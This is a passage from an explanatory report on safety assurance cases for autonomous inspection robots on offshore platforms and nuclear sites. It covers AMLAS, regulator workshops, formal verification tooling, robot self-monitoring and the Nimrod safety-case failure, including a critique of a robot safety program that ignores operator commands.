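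*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) contains a complete AMLAS case for a pedestrian detector that triggers a car's emergency brake. The detector closely resembles a robot's person detector. By the paper's count, the AMLAS process includes 34 pieces of safety evidence. That is a lot of paperwork for one component, but much of it, such as the data requirements, would be hard to reconstruct later.

AMLAS suits the person detector better than the walking controller because it focuses on networks trained on labelled examples before deployment. Hawkins and colleagues say only that other kinds of machine learning, such as reinforcement learning, may also benefit from it. SCSC, the British Safety-Critical Systems Club, has added material on reinforcement learning to its own assurance objectives, which it links to AMLAS. One objective now requires the system to tolerate operating inputs that are inconsistent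 with its training inputs. For a walking robot, that could mean a kind of grating it never encountered in simulation. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional networks, not large language models, so a robot that reads gauges with a large language model needs further arguments.

AMLAS also takes the safety requirements for the whole robot as given. If nobody noticed that the robot has to clear the stair in an alarm, the detector's case could be complete while the robot was still unsafe. York's companion guidance, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), covers the whole system. Engineers start with the operating domain and the dangerous situations that could arise in it, decide how the robot should stay safe, and turn that decision into design requirements. They also have to consider what happens when the robot leaves its operating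 domain, for example because a visitor walks right up to it.

### Offshore and nuclear practice

Britain's nuclear industry also relies on safety cases, but its regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has more opportunities to stop a project along the way:

| | Offshore platform | Nuclear site |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | One safety case for the installation | Safety cases for plant and operations, under a site licence |
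| Adding a robot | The regulator must accept a revised case if the change is material | The site grades the change by its possible consequences, and ONR can require its consent at set stages |
| Independent check | A verifier examines safety-critical equipment | Assessors outside the project review the case, and ONR examines selected parts |
| Typical robot hazards | Igniting gas, falling on people, blocking escape | Contamination, radiation damage, dropping or hitting radioactive material |

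A robot in a radioactive cell is therefore more likely to need its own safety case than a camera robot on a platform. An offshore duty holder whose robot uses shared stairs would do well to copy the nuclear practice of setting stages that need approval, even if the law does not require them.

Neither industry has a detailed rulebook for autonomy. Luckcuck and Farrell (2020), in *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems*, describe ONR's guidance as more descriptive than prescriptive, which makes it hard to turn into formal requirements. ONR then had no guidance specific to autonomous systems. Two workshops with ONR, nuclear companies and robot developers found no standard good practice for building such robots so that they can be robustly verified.

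The workshops identified hazards that an assurance case for an inspection round could easily omit. Someone also has to transport, clean and repair the robot, so on an unstaffed platform the case should include the technician's journey.

In September 2024, ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. As *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* summarises them, the evidence should be proportionate to how much the AI decides alone and how serious a mistake would be. By that standard, a robot that climbs above people needs a much stronger case than one that photographs gauges behind a fence.

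Nuclear experience is probably more useful to offshore companies as a model for preparing an assurance case than as evidence about robots working near people. In a nuclear cell, walls and access controls often keep workers away from the robot, whereas a platform crew needs to use the same stairs as the robot every day.

### What regulators asked to see

On 2 September 2024, representatives of six British regulatory and assurance bodies met researchers in Manchester to discuss autonomous inspection robots. They came from HSE, ONR, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Environment Agency and the Civil Aviation Authority. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports their answers by topic to keep them anonymous, so a duty holder cannot tell which came from HSE.

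The left column lists some of the evidence the participants wanted. The right column applies it to the stair and is an inference:

| Evidence | On the stair |
|---|---|
| Tests showing that the safety system is independent of the AI | A separate scanner can forbid a climb when the learned detector misses someone |
| Stated assumptions about the robot and its surroundings | "No ice on the grating", with a way to check it |
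| Behaviour in normal and fallback modes | What the robot does if a motor weakens halfway up |
| Proof that people can intervene when needed | Timed takeovers by ordinary supervisors, not by the designers |
| Measures against foreseeable misuse | A test in which someone ignores the warning light |
| A comparison of several designs under the ALARP principle | One robot that climbs, one robot on each deck, or fixed cameras |
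| Plans for maintenance and recovery | Who moves a broken robot, and how |

The comparison of designs may be the most valuable item. A second robot on the other deck would remove both the stair hazard and the doubt about interrupted climbs. The participants wanted an early safety case partly because a company that has already bought a climbing robot is less likely to consider this alternative.

The assurance case can claim that the safety system is independent of the AI only until the robot starts a climb, because stopping after that relies on the learned walking controller. A supervisor on shore is too slow to prevent most collisions, so tests of the supervisor taking over are better evidence for slower decisions, such as whether the robot should wait or turn back before a climb.

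Discussing a nuclear inspection robot, participants advised limiting the safety claims to the autonomous parts and using proven technology elsewhere. They also wanted hardware that compensates for software errors. For railways, they raised the problem of trespassers, who will not have been trained. Visitors to an offshore platform are easier to brief, but they may still forget the briefing.

The report sets no thresholds for acceptable evidence, such as how many trials are enough or how separate two systems must be to count as independent, and it is not binding on any of the six bodies. A manufacturer can use the list to find missing evidence, but having evidence under every heading does not make a case strong if that evidence is weak.

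### Keeping a case up to date

An assurance case, like a proof or a trial, applies to one version of the robot, but it also applies to one version of the platform. According to a literature review cited in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, companies mostly update safety cases by hand, which is expensive and leads to errors.

The study tries to automate part of this work for an illustrative wheeled robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A safety program between the navigation software and the wheels has three modes. In Patrol mode the robot drives at full speed, in Caution mode it slows down, and in Emergency Retrieval mode it stops and waits for someone to collect it.

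The researchers first modelled the robot in RoboChart, where engineers draw a robot's software as state machines that a model checker can search. The checker searched 209 states of the safety program and found none in which the program could get stuck. A second model, in PRISM, added probabilities, such as an assumed 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move, which gives a chance of about 4% over four moves.

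A plug-in connects the PRISM results to the assurance case. When an engineer saves the file that lists the required properties, the plug-in runs PRISM, reads the results and rebuilds the argument. It creates one main claim and a sub-claim for each property, with the result attached as evidence. Engineers still have to link the RoboChart results by hand.

This prevents copying errors, but it cannot establish that a formula means what the claim beside it says. One property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. In the notation used earlier for the alarm rule, the printed formula is

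$$P_{\ge 1}\,[\,F(\text{warning} \wedge \text{Caution})\,]$$

It requires the robot to be certain of experiencing warning-level radiation in Caution mode at some point. A patrol that finds no radiation would break this requirement, although nothing went wrong, and with the model's own probabilities about two patrols in three would find none. A formula closer to the claim would be

$$P_{\ge 1}\,[\,G(\text{warning} \rightarrow F\ \text{Caution})\,]$$

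with an exception for radiation that becomes critical first. A person has to catch this kind of mismatch. The plug-in as described also reacts only to changes in the list of properties, so an engineer who changes the robot model alone would have to start the update.

The design also conflicts with what the regulators asked for. In Caution and Emergency Retrieval modes, the safety program ignores commands from the person in charge, to prevent unsafe overrides. That may be right for a command to drive into stronger radiation, but the program also ignores a command to drive away from it. The paper in one place calls the emergency mode "immediate withdrawal", yet the modelled robot stays where it is, and someone may have to enter the radiation to fetch it.

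The researchers also plan monitors that would reopen a claim during operation, for example when confidence in it falls below 95% or the robot detects a broken assumption. Each claim would include an estimate of the cost of renewing its evidence. Because this is future work, the study demonstrates automatic updates only for a design model, not for a working robot.

A duty holder can do a simpler version of this now by listing the events that reopen each claim. A new walking controller would reopen the claim about falls, new overalls would reopen the claim about detection, and a repaired stair would reopen the assumption about the grating. A fall with someone nearby should stop the climbs until somebody has reviewed the whole case.

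### Robots that check their own limits

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed that robots do part of this checking themselves. They use "self-certification" to mean that a robot assesses whether it is still within the limits under which people certified it. They do not expect it to recertify itself after leaving those limits.

The robot would carry a description of its parts, tasks, safety limits and interactions with people. In one example, a drone must report its status every second, and its antenna is damaged. If the antenna can still send but not receive, the drone can keep reporting. If it can do neither, the drone looks for another way to communicate and, as a last resort, makes an emergency landing. Engineers would write the monitors by hand at first, because extracting them automatically from a long safety case would be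 very difficult.

A sensor that normally sends 20 readings a second is probably faulty if it sends only 10, but one that sends wrong readings at the normal rate may go unnoticed. Dinmohammadi, Flynn and colleagues, in *Certification of Safe and Trusted Robotic Inspection of Assets*, want robots to predict wear in their parts as well as detect faults, but point out that most operating data come from healthy robots. Software trained on such data has few failures to learn from.

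In *Self-Certification and Safety Compliance for Robotics Platforms*, Zaki, Flynn and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the idea on a wheeled Husky robot that inspected a confined space out of its supervisor's sight. During the mission, software diagnosed faults in critical parts and took them into account when making decisions. Radar detected people inside and outside the space, and a digital model of the robot and the site kept the supervisor informed. The demonstration supports the claim that a robot can run such checks while it works, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the checks would be wrong, especially for a legged robot on a wet stair.

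Before a climb, a robot could usefully check its battery, motor temperatures, software version and the weather. But if the certified limits are wrong, a robot that stays within them will still report no problem. In the stair-climbing example, nobody has tested interrupted climbs, so the robot has no limit to check against.

Fisher and colleagues say that the robot would in effect certify itself on the manufacturer's behalf. Dinmohammadi and colleagues place responsibility with people when a robot has little autonomy, which leaves responsibility for more autonomous robots less clear. On a British platform, the duty holder would keep its legal duties whatever the robot reported, and the manufacturer would remain answerable for the product it sold. "Self-monitoring" would be a more accurate name than "self-certification", which may suggest to a crew that someone has already checked the robot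 today.

### When a persuasive case is wrong

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious design flaws and that the people involved had generally assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A company could easily make the same mistake about its robots after 90,000 successful inspections.

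Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases in general because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports their argument. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Fisher and colleagues add that certification establishes only that a system is legally "safe enough". An autonomous robot can meet an almost unlimited number of situations, so the analysis behind its safety case will always be incomplete, and that analysis may fail entirely if someone uses the robot in a way the designer did not expect.

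Regulators also differ on whether to use assurance cases. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that two NASA studies favoured them for increasingly autonomous aircraft, while the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning did not mention them.

An assurance case can record doubts, along with the evidence that would settle each one. A doubt about how a robot behaves when its climb is interrupted is more useful to a regulator than records of another hundred uninterrupted climbs. But recording doubts helps only if an unresolved one can stop the project. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft listed many hazards that were still unresolved when the work was declared complete.

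Independent assessment is another safeguard, but it also failed on the Nimrod, where the review found that the independent adviser had not done its job properly. An assessor who only reads the documents sees only what the manufacturer chose to include. It would be better to give assessors time on the robot and a budget for their own tests. For example, they could send a dummy onto the stair at the worst moment and see what happens.

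Researchers have also tried to measure confidence in an assurance case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* lists three approaches. Bayesian networks calculate how the probability of one claim depends on others. Dempster–Shafer theory can assign some weight to "don't know" instead of dividing it all between true and false. Baconian methods count how many of the identified doubts engineers have eliminated.

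Even simple arithmetic can correct an overconfident reader. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four stair sub-claims, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

An assessor who is comfortable with every part of the case should therefore still allow for a nearly one-in-five chance that some part is wrong.

Most of the starting figures are opinions, and a calculation can make them look like measurements. The Baconian count avoids made-up probabilities but gives every doubt the same weight. A summary with "seven of eight doubts resolved" would look reassuring even if the unresolved one is whether the robot falls when it meets someone on the stairs.
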